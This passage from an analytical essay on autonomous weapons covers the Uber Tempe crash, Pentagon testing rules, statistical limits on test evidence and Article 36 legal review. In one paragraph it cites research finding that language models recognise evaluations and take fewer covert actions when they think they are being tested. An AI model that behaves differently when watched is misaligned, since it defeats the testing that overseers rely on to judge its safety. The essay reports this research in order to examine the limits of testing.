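A hazard analysis covers only the situations its analysts thought of, but its gaps are still informative, because designers cannot provide for a situation that nobody specified. A network may still respond correctly to such a situation, since learned rules sometimes work on unfamiliar cases, but this would be luck, because nobody chose or checked the response.

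People outside the team can often spot a gap in the development record more easily than the team can, if they have something to compare it with. Stumborg and colleagues drew up 565 questions about risk from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. A reviewer can go through the list and mark the questions that the record leaves unanswered. A buyer can also turn each question into a contract term that a tester can check. In an invented example, "Can the weapon recognise an ambulance?" becomes "The weapon shall recognise an ambulance".

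An unanswered question gives the reviewer something specific to ask about, and once the reviewer has asked, nobody can call the risk unimaginable. The lack of an answer doesn't prove negligence, because the answer may be in another file, or the team may have had a good reason to think the question irrelevant.

### The crash in Tempe

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved a gap of this sort. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, when one of Uber's test cars approached at about 44 miles per hour. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs how the car's software classified her:

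| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
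| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors worked, and the software tracked Herzberg until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to calculate that she was walking steadily across the road.

The software also based its predictions on assumed goals. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, and it treated an object classified as "other" as stationary. It did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. It could still predict that a person would cross from the way they were moving, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

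The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the safety driver a chance to take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the delay began. When it ended, the software sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent a collision entirely. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

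The software predicted the collision too late for the car to stop within Uber's braking limit, according to a rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds. Stopping in time from 1.2 seconds away would have required braking at more than 8 metres per second squared, and Uber had capped the software at 7. From 2.5 seconds away, about 4 would have been enough.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies' reasons were that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a physical test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found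 that the standard car would avoid a dummy or hit it much more slowly.

That left the driver as the main safeguard. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban. Vasquez spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. A hazard analysis that listed "the driver will intervene" as a safeguard should have included those 18 cases under remaining risk.

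Uber already knew that people jaywalk. Its training course prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they saw jaywalkers routinely. Its cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Yet its limits on testing in Tempe covered speed, type of road, weather and road surface, but not pedestrians or darkness. Anyone who compared the training course with the software's list of pedestrian goals would have found the mismatch without reading any code. But Uber had no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

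The remedies were feasible too. According to Uber's own simulation, the software it had by September 2018 would have classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped for her. Uber later changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's safeguards could work alongside its software. Uber could therefore have learned of this risk and had the power to reduce it, which meets two of the three conditions for control, and a company testing cars on public roads plainly had a duty to look for such risks.

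None of this led to charges against Uber. The county's prosecutors had worked with the company before, so they passed the charging decision to another Arizona county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". In the one-page letter, Polk gave no reasons and didn't discuss individual engineers. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, NHPR reported in *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Vasquez's lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left Vasquez alone in the car.

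### From cars to weapons

In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* (2026), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that armed forces should learn from such failures. She looks at cars partly because US regulators require companies to report self-driving car crashes, while armed forces don't disclose their problems with AI. The technology is also similar, since both self-driving cars and many autonomous weapons use neural networks to recognise objects.

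Cummings sorts self-driving crashes in California in 2023 into four types. In half of them, the car had possibly braked for something that wasn't there, and the vehicle behind ran into it. Another 33 per cent followed unexpected actions by others. In 10 per cent the car missed an object, and in 7 per cent it planned badly, such as by choosing an unsafe path around a cyclist. She says designers had anticipated only the last two types. If so, no development record would have revealed the types that made up the other 83 per cent of crashes, which would be a serious problem for Bo's argument.

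The NTSB report gives reason to doubt this. Uber programmed its one-second delay because it expected false alarms. Its self-driving cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Some of these were surely ordinary accidents, and Cummings only infers false detections from rear-end crashes. But the pattern she presents as a surprise of deployment was already visible in Uber's files in 2018. "Unexpected actions by others" is also a broad category. Any designer knows that people do odd things on roads, even if nobody can predict what a particular person will do. Designers probably foresaw these kinds of failure without knowing how often they would happen.

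Cummings's main example of an unexpected action is a 2023 crash in San Francisco. Another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. Cummings says the software "forgot" the pedestrian because computer vision has no memory. That is true of a network that processes one image at a time, but programmers can store what it detects. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. A drone that loses sight of its target under a bridge needs the same kind of memory, and reviewers can check the design for it.

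Cummings also ranks uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and by non-determinism. Weapons that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, score highest on both scales. Part of her case against them rests on tests of GPT-4, which newer models have long overtaken. The second scale has a deeper problem, because a completely deterministic drone can still attack tractors. Ranking systems by how well people can predict their behaviour would serve her purpose better.

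She doesn't want to ban AI in weapons, because the same technology runs household devices and aircraft. She wants far more testing on physical ranges, since self-driving companies discovered many failures only on real roads. She thinks weapons need such testing even more than cars do, because self-driving cars still have remote human operators to help them, while weapons move too fast for people to supervise.

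The kinds of failure carry over to weapons better than the percentages do. A false detection that could cause a rear-end crash in a car might make a drone dive at a shadow. Switching between classifications, as happened in Tempe, would tend to protect people from the drone, because it attacks only after ten successive frames pass the threshold. The drone is more dangerous when it makes the same wrong classification with high confidence in frame after frame. When the classification is uncertain, a car can usually slow down, but a weapon will hold its fire only if someone has programmed it to.

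Self-driving cars also face a simpler task than autonomous weapons in some respects. They can drive one route thousands of times before anyone relies on them, and other road users seldom try to fool their sensors. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* adds that programmers know traffic law much better than the law of armed conflict. The lesson from Tempe that applies most directly to weapons concerns organisation, since one part of the company prepared for a danger that another part had left out of the software.

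### When nobody holds the whole record

Critics can object that this comparison is unrealistic for weapons. One contractor may train the network, another may build the airframe and a third may write the manual, and security rules may keep each from reading the others' files. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports on an internal Pentagon memo that blames outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission. Perhaps no one person could have foreseen the risk, as with the labeller and the integrator who never spoke.

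This is a good defence for a labeller who was never allowed to learn where the drone would fly, but a poor one for whoever divided up the work. A government that buys a weapon can give a cleared official access to all the files and the job of looking for mismatches between them. Stumborg and colleagues would go further and make a human legally accountable for the system at all times. If nobody is assigned to look for mismatches, that is itself a foreseeable risk, which the people who run the programme can correct.

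The list of questions that a weapon's makers should answer need not be classified, even if some of the answers, such as error rates, must be. Stumborg and colleagues recommend publishing their list as widely as possible to build public trust and attract skilled staff and allies, and the study's sponsors agreed to release the report. Critics can then propose missing questions without seeing the answers.

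Uber's case suggests that secrecy is only part of the problem. Its files were not classified and belonged to one company, yet nobody compared the training course with the software design. Outsiders had little chance to do so, because federal policy made safety self-assessments voluntary and Uber submitted one only in November 2018, after the crash. The NTSB recommended making these assessments compulsory for companies that test automated cars, and NHTSA (2020), the federal road-safety regulator, replied to that recommendation.

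After the crash, Uber set up a safety department independent of its developers and let any employee with a safety concern request a halt to testing. A defence contractor could do both without declassifying anything. With such a department, the overruled engineer could have sent the memo to someone other than the manager who wanted to ship the weapon.

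## What a test record can and cannot show

A test record contains the results of trials and simulations, along with the conditions and software version they covered. Before a weapon goes into service, this record is the main source of figures on how often the weapon fails. Testing can also reveal hazards that are missing from the development record because nobody thought of them. The trial on 200 tractors, for example, revealed the trouble with raised loaders, which nobody had put in the requirements.

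Some scholars treat testing as a kind of control. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the level of trust a person can have in its performance. That trust usually rests on good test results. The level of trust that a given number of trials can justify can be partly calculated, and it is often disappointingly low.

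### From simulation to soldiers

Testing usually starts on a computer. For the imaginary drone, engineers build a virtual valley, fill it with virtual vehicles and fly the software through it thousands of times a night. They can include events too dangerous to stage, such as a child running towards a tank. But the simulator contains only what its makers put in. If the simulated smoke is an even grey haze, while real smoke drifts in dark patches that look like vehicles, the simulated flights will not reveal whether the software confuses the two, however many the engineers run.

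Component tests examine one part at a time. Testers run the network on photographs not used in training, put the camera in a cold chamber and cut the radio link on a workbench. Parts that pass these tests can still fail when combined. For example, the network may need a fifth of a second to process each frame, and by then a fast vehicle will have moved several metres from the position given to the steering software.

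In live trials, the whole drone flies over a military range with an inert warhead. The dust, vibration and glare are real, but each flight takes time and people. A range also has a limited number of vehicles, and repeated flights past the same parked trucks add little new information.

In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use the weapon. They plan missions, misread the display and launch the drone when they are tired, while another team plays the enemy and hides its vehicles. The engineers who built the drone know how to get good results from it, and often use that knowledge without noticing. Soldiers lack it, so the tests check the manual, the training and the display as well as the software.

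Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks that a weapon meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. A drone whose specification does not distinguish armoured ambulances from troop carriers could pass verification but would fail validation.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires verification and validation of hardware and software. It also requires developmental tests, in which engineers look for faults, and realistic operational tests. These rules apply regardless of how the Pentagon buys the weapon or whether its central testing office oversees the programme. The tests must cover adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", try to break into the software and check that any AI is robust.

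Before the Pentagon fields most new kinds of autonomous weapon, three senior officials must confirm that the tests assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions and that programmers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's testing rules.

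The 2012 version of the directive said these measures would "ensure" that weapons worked properly. The 2023 version says they will "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023), a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, calls a softer requirement. The new wording is also more accurate, because no finite number of trials can guarantee the result of the next one. But the directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient, and it leaves officials to work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

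The directive has general rules on testing AI, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives more detailed procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore a little unfair to criticize the directive for lacking specific testing protocols for AI.

The update that the President ordered in June 2026 may change those rules. NOTUS reports that a Senate defence bill would put some of them into law and make the Pentagon share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the bill's path through Congress as uncertain, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

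### The testing office after 2025

Staffing for weapons testing has changed more than the rules. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests. The office is independent of the armed services that develop weapons. It approves operational test plans for the largest programmes, evaluates the results and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

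In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The office had 94 staff before the cut, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified the cut by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions".

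The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). A letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), quotes many of its figures. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. There were about two programmes for each civilian post before the cut and nearly six after it. Some officers told the auditors that they now had programmes in areas they knew little about. For roughly two months they also had no access to the central store of test data, because Hegseth's order had ended the contract with the institute that managed it.

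Oversight is weakest for weapons bought through the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track that skips some of the usual purchasing steps. Congress gave the testing office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110. The auditors heard concerns that the armed services might be using the fast track to avoid operational testing. The directive still requires tests for an autonomous weapon bought this way, but the service that wants the weapon may be the only one checking the tests.

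Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports the auditors' warning about "undocumented shortfalls". The lack of documentation matters for foresight because a commander can allow for a known weakness, but a weakness that nobody found or wrote down doesn't help anyone foresee a failure.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the office continued its mission of ensuring adequate testing. The audit does not contradict this, because it measured the office's capacity and did not count weapon failures. But outsiders will find the claim hard to judge. According to the letter to Hegseth, by the end of July 2026 the office's website no longer carried any of its unclassified annual reports.

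The Pentagon may yet improve its testing policies. An earlier audit, from December 2025, found that the policies covering most weapons spending largely failed to involve testers early, when they can still influence a design. GAO notes that the department agreed with a recommendation to revise the policies and planned to do so by the end of 2026.

### The rule of three

Probability limits what even a fully staffed testing office could show. Suppose testers fly the drone past civilian trucks *n* times and it never attacks one. If the chance of a wrongful attack is *p* in every trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no wrongful attacks in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

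A high failure rate would make a clean run unlikely. Testers can therefore ask for the highest *p* that would still produce a clean run 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 per cent. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial is a twenty-minute flight, one drone flying day and night would need almost fourteen months.

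The 95 per cent means that if the true failure rate were above 1 per cent, fewer than 5 in 100 such test campaigns would produce no failures. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that this drone's rate is below 1 per cent, which would also depend on what people knew about the drone beforehand. The bound does not show that the drone is bad either, since the true rate could be zero. But a drone that attacks 1 truck in 200 would get through 300 trials without a mistake about 22 per cent of the time, so 300 trials without a mistake are weak evidence that a drone fails less often than that.

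Failures during the test raise the bound to about 4.7/*n* with one failure and about 7.8/*n* with three. The imaginary drone accepted 3 of 500 civilian trucks, a measured rate of 0.6 per cent, but the upper bound is about 1.5 per cent. On the road with 1,000 trucks, the test results are therefore consistent with either 6 or about 15 civilian trucks among the accepted targets. With 15, nearly two-thirds of the accepted targets would be civilian.

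Testers break the assumption of independence more often than any other. Suppose they fly a drone thirty times past each of ten trucks. If the drone's errors depend mainly on what a truck looks like, the 300 flights amount to only ten trials, and ten trials without an error are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. Successive video frames are even less independent, because a tarpaulin that looks like a turret in one frame will look like one in the next. A reader of a test record should therefore count different vehicles, places and days before counting flights.

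Testers can run 30,000 simulated trials in a weekend, but applying the formula to them gives a bound only on the failure rate inside the simulator. To apply that bound to the real drone, someone has to show that the same scenes give the same results in the simulator and on the range, and the number of real flights limits how well anyone can show this.

### Clear air and smoke

The rule of three also assumes that future encounters will come from the same mixture of conditions as the trials. Suppose the recogniser makes an error in 1 per cent of encounters in clear air and 20 per cent in smoke, and that 90 per cent of the trials are in clear air. If soldiers then use the drone in a burning town, where more of the encounters are in smoke, its error rate will be higher than the trials suggest.

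| | Share in clear air | Share in smoke | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% |
| Burning town | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.4% |

The error rate in the town is more than four times as high as on the range, although the software is identical and the testers measured everything correctly. More trials on the same range would have made the estimate of 2.9 per cent more precise, but they would not have measured the error rate in the town.

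A record that gives a separate rate for each of the two conditions is far more useful than one that gives only the total, because anyone who can estimate how much smoke to expect in a new place can then work out the third column for it. The record also has to include the number of trials behind each rate. In a test of 1,000 encounters on this range, only 100 would have been in smoke, so there would be less evidence for the smoke rate, which matters most in the town.

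The testers can't do this calculation for a condition they never tried. Suppose the drone has 300 clean trials, all in summer, and 10 per cent of its encounters in service will be in snow. The trials put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the summer error rate, but the rate in snow could be as high as 100 per cent. The testers can therefore promise only that the overall error rate is no higher than 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9 per cent. An engineer may have good reasons to think that the recogniser works in snow, but those reasons don't come from the trials.

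Testing a system in every combination of conditions takes a large number of trials. Four kinds of weather, three times of day and five kinds of terrain make 60 combinations. If testers need 300 trials without an error to show an error rate below 1 per cent in each combination, they would need 18,000 trials in all, even before varying the season, the camera or the enemy's camouflage.

An experimental US Air Force target-recognition program showed the problem on a small scale. Patrick Tucker described it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate. It Was More Like 25%* (Defense One, 2021). According to Major General Daniel Simpson, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from a second sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time,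 although its stated confidence was 90 per cent.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. He gave only rough figures, so the experiment can't show how common such gaps are, and recognition software has improved a great deal since 2021. But the experiment does show that a program's confidence can stay high when its accuracy falls sharply.

Armed forces seldom publish figures like these, but Katrina Manson (2024) reported a later set in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*. They concern Maven, software that picks out possible targets for American soldiers to consider. Soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, but Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in snow. An autonomous weapon with a similar recogniser would have no soldiers to catch its mistakes, and a single average over all seasons would not show how often it failed in snow.

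### What survives retraining

Retraining a network may change millions of weights at once. The new network may recognise raised loaders correctly but make mistakes with cement mixers, which the old one handled well. Strictly speaking, the count of error-free trials therefore restarts at zero after each retraining.

Much of the earlier testing can still be useful after an update. Tests of the airframe, the fuse and the radio remain valid if the update didn't affect them, for example by making the processor run hotter. The list of known failure types is as useful as before, because testers know to try loaders again. They can also run the new network on every stored image overnight. Recordings of live flights are less useful, because the old software determined the route.

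Some of the old result can carry over too. The new network can make an error that the old one avoided only where the two networks disagree, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose the old network made no errors in 300 trials, which puts its error rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Testers then run the old and new networks on 3,000 fresh images from the same conditions, and the two give the same answer every time. By the rule of three, they disagree on at most 0.1 per cent of such images, so the new network's error rate is at most 1.1 per cent. Each bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence in the 1.1 per cent figure is at least 90 per cent.

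This comparison takes little work because nobody has to label the images. It works best for small updates. If the team retrained the network to change its output for tractors, the two networks' outputs will differ on images of tractors, and a person will have to check those images to decide which network is right.

Stored images also become weaker evidence if a team keeps using them to choose between versions of a network. Suppose the team tests 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 1 per cent, on the same 300 images. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of making no errors. If the versions make their errors independently, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will make none. The team picks that version, reports no errors in 300 and believes it has found an improvement, although the version's true error rate is the same as the others'. The team can catch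 this mistake by testing the chosen version on images it has kept unused until then.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon trained on data from many climates but validated only in temperate Europe. As its developers keep adjusting it to do well there, its European test results would improve, but it may get worse in tropical settings, even though its training covered them.

The Pentagon's directive deals with updates mainly through "operating states", which describe the system's status. For the drone, these might be searching, tracking and diving. Each new or revised state requires additional testing, and changes in how the system moves between states may require another operational test of the whole weapon. This works well for hand-written rules, but retraining can change which vehicles the drone attacks without adding or removing any states. The directive also requires testers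 to identify "other relevant changes". A careful tester would include new weights, but a hurried one could read the phrase as not covering them.

The directive also makes much of this work depend on instructions from DOT&E, the office that lost most of its civilian posts. It requires that programmers be able to change a weapon's software rapidly. Fast updates are useful when a weapon has a dangerous fault, but every update makes the existing test record a little less relevant, and a weapon that gets a new network each month may never undergo 300 trials with any one network.

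### Weapons built on general-purpose models

Using a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, in a weapon would add a difficulty that more trials cannot fix, because such models can often tell when they are being tested. The problem is hypothetical for now, since the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from ordinary use in 1,000 records. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, against 0.92 for people. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that this recognition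 also changes behaviour, since models took fewer covert actions when they took their situation to be a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts, warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. If a weapon's model behaved more cautiously on a range than in combat, the rule of three would still give a bound of 1 in 10,000 after 30,000 clean trials, but that bound would apply only to its behaviour on ranges. Testers could make the range harder to recognise, but they would have to show that they had succeeded.

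### Testing to find failures

Perhaps testing should be judged by the faults it finds. Engineers test a machine to learn how it fails, so that they can repair it or keep it away from the situations in which it fails, and few expect a test to prove that it is safe. A single trial can expose a fault, so on this view it hardly matters that 300 trials can't establish a rate of 1 in 10,000.

This reply is strong for faults that someone already suspects. If 1 vehicle in 1,000 on the road is a tractor with a raised loader, testers must photograph about 3,000 vehicles at random to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If they already suspect that raised loaders cause errors, they can borrow eight tractors and find the fault in an afternoon. The suspicion might come from a hazard analysis, an accident with another weapon or a colleague who knows farm machinery.

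Deliberately difficult tests do not measure how often a system will fail in the field. If half of the raised loaders in a test fool the recogniser, testers still need to estimate how common raised loaders are before they can work out a field rate. Testers can't design a difficult test for a fault that nobody suspects, so they have to sample at random and apply the rule of three. A test programme therefore needs both kinds of trial, and its record should report them separately.

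Limits on use are the other half of the reply, and the smoke example shows how much they can reduce errors. Suppose programmers add a rule that makes the drone break off when it detects smoke, and the detector misses 1 smoky encounter in 10. Of 100 encounters in the burning town, 40 are in clear air and 60 are in smoke, and the detector misses 6 of the smoky ones. The expected number of errors is 0.4 in clear air and 1.2 in smoke, or 1.6 in total, compared with 12.4 without the rule. To justify the rule, testers only had to find that the drone was unsafe in smoke, not prove that it was safe there.

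The rule also makes the drone break off in 54 of the 100 encounters. A commander who is losing the town will want to switch the rule off. The directive does require commanders to use autonomous weapons consistently with their testing, and calls for monitoring to catch changes in the surroundings, the data and the use. Both depend on someone in the field knowing what the testers tried.

So the reply succeeds for a weapon that stays within its tested conditions, provided that its users know what those conditions were. It fails when officials treat a clean record as permission to use the weapon anywhere. Programmers have considerable influence over which of these happens. After the tests, they can foresee that the drone will do badly in smoke, and they know roughly how badly. If the manual gives only the overall rate of 2.9 per cent, a commander looking at a burning town cannot work out that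 the rate there is 12.4 per cent. One more line in the manual, giving separate rates for clear air and smoke, would let the commander calculate it in a minute.

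## What legal review adds, and what it assumes about use

A commander can use a good test record to work out how often the drone is likely to attack civilian trucks, but not whether the law allows anyone to use a drone that does. That is a question for legal review, in which a state checks, before it uses a weapon, whether the use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The review is one of the four records in which Bo looks for foreseeable risks. It can reveal them because the reviewer has to ask where the armed forces will use the weapon, and against what.

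### Article 36

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes this duty to review weapons as one of the few rules of international humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

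The duty therefore begins with the first studies of a weapon. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), the ICRC's manual, advises states that make weapons to review them at the design stage, again when they build and test prototypes, and in any case before they sign a production contract. A state that buys a finished weapon must do its own review before signing the purchase contract, and cannot simply accept the seller's opinion that the weapon is lawful. "New" means new to that state, so a forty-year-old missile needs a review if the buyer has never owned one.

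More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and India are not. Lawand thinks the duty arguably binds them too, because a state that may not use unlawful weapons has to find out which ones are unlawful. Two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, write in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that lawyers do not generally regard Article 36 as customary law, which would also bind states outside the Protocol. They add that other commitments, such as the promise to respect the law of armed conflict, may imply a similar duty. The dispute has little effect on whether the United States reviews weapons, since it set up a formal procedure in 1974, three years before the Protocol, and still requires a review of every new or modified weapon.

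The words "in some or all circumstances" mean that a reviewer can find a weapon unlawful in every use or only in some. Poison is always unlawful, so a reviewer must reject it. A bomb with a very wide blast may be lawful against a warship at sea but unlawful against a single army lorry in a market. The reviewer of such a weapon has to identify the situations in which its use would be unlawful, and Lawand recommends putting the resulting limits into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Most autonomous weapons are also lawful in some situations and unlawful in others, so these limits are usually the most informative part of their reviews.

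### Normal or expected use

A reviewer could never list every circumstance in which soldiers might use a weapon, so the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which Lawand quotes, confines the review to the weapon's "normal or expected use". A state "is not required to foresee or analyse all possible misuses", because people can use almost any weapon unlawfully. A soldier can shoot a prisoner with any rifle, for example, so a reviewer learns nothing about a particular rifle by considering that misuse.

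This limits what the reviewer is legally required to foresee, but errors in planned use are still included. If soldiers launch the drone over farmland, as planned, and it dives at a tractor, nobody has misused it, and the reviewer should have considered that error. The reviewer does not have to consider an officer deliberately sending the drone to a refugee camp, or the armed forces using it somewhere nobody expects them to.

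Lawyers differ slightly on which uses a review must cover. Boothby, in an essay for the Lieber Institute, says reviewers usually work from the intended circumstances of use and need not consider any others. Lawand's test also covers how soldiers are likely to use the weapon on the battlefield, whatever its designers intended. If an army buys a drone for the desert and then trains its crews in a mock town, everyone in the brigade expects to fight in a town, even though no document lists that as an intended use. Lawand's wording is better because under Boothby's a state could avoid reviewing an expected use by leaving it out of the paperwork. Boothby does say that a change in intended use requires further legal advice, but that helps only if someone tells the lawyers about the change.

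Programmers may know of risks outside what the state must examine in a legal review. An engineer who has watched a drone mistake shop awnings for gun turrets can foresee similar mistakes in towns, even if nobody asked the reviewer about use there. Bo's argument depends on what the programmer could have foreseen, so the review's narrow scope is a weak excuse.

### Reviewing a drone for the desert

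Suppose an army wants the imaginary drone for use in open desert, at least 20 kilometres from any settlement. In some countries a single military lawyer would review it after consulting experts, and in others the review would go to a committee that often includes a doctor and engineers.

The reviewer starts with a technical description, which for any weapon includes its range, warhead and fuse. For the drone, it should also include the target classes, the firing threshold and the software version. Without the version number, nobody could later tell which version of the drone the review covered.

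The army states that the drone will search for armoured vehicles for up to thirty minutes at a time. The reviewer next compares this intended use with the army's tactics and training plans, since Lawand says a state's review must include how soldiers will use a weapon.

The reviewer then turns to the test evidence. Lawand's list includes the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, its failure rates, the area the weapon covers, and whether users can limit its effects in time and space. Lawand also thinks reviewers should have the power to order further tests. Suppose the trial in which the drone accepted 3 of 500 civilian trucks took place in desert conditions. The reviewer has a measured error rate of 0.6 per cent for those conditions.

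To check for prohibited effects, the reviewer first looks for rules against this type of weapon, such as the bans on chemical weapons, on lasers designed to blind people permanently and on fragments that X-rays cannot detect. If none applies, the reviewer considers the general rules against unnecessary suffering and against widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. A weapon that no existing rule covers can still fail if it offends the principles of humanity or the public conscience. The drone has an ordinary explosive warhead, so it passes all these checks quickly.

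The harder question is whether soldiers can direct the drone at military targets. Suppose a civilian truck strays into the search area in 1 search out of 20. At the measured error rate, the drone would accept a civilian truck as a target about once every 3,300 searches. The reviewer decides that this is low enough, but attaches the conditions that the drone be used only in open desert, at least 20 kilometres from any settlement, for at most thirty minutes per flight, and with the software version that the testers used.

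The reviewer could also refuse approval or first require a change, such as a separate class for armoured ambulances. Lawand finds it hard to see how a state could justify acquiring a weapon without a favourable decision. In this case the reviewer approves the drone, and the army copies the conditions into its operating procedures.

### The same drone in a town

Two years later, enemy tanks enter a town, and a commander asks to use the drone there. Its software and warhead haven't changed, but the approval doesn't cover towns and the reasoning behind it no longer applies. If 2,000 civilian vehicles come into view during a search, the drone would accept about 12 of them as targets at the desert error rate. The true number could be much higher, because the testers never showed the drone a delivery van half hidden by a wall. Even a correct hit on a tank might kill people in the shop next to it.

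Using the drone in the town requires new evidence, which a lawyer can't get by rereading the old file. Suppose the reviewer would accept the drone picking a civilian vehicle in at most one search in 100. With 2,000 civilian vehicles in each search, the error rate per vehicle could be no higher than about 1 in 200,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 600,000 independent trials without an error to show that.

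The reviewer will probably refuse the request as it stands, but could approve a narrower use, such as attacks inside a walled army depot that civilians never enter. The reviewer could also require an operator to confirm every target, in which case the drone would no longer be an autonomous weapon when soldiers used it in the town. The law does not set a figure such as one search in a hundred, so somebody has to choose one.

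### What autonomy changes

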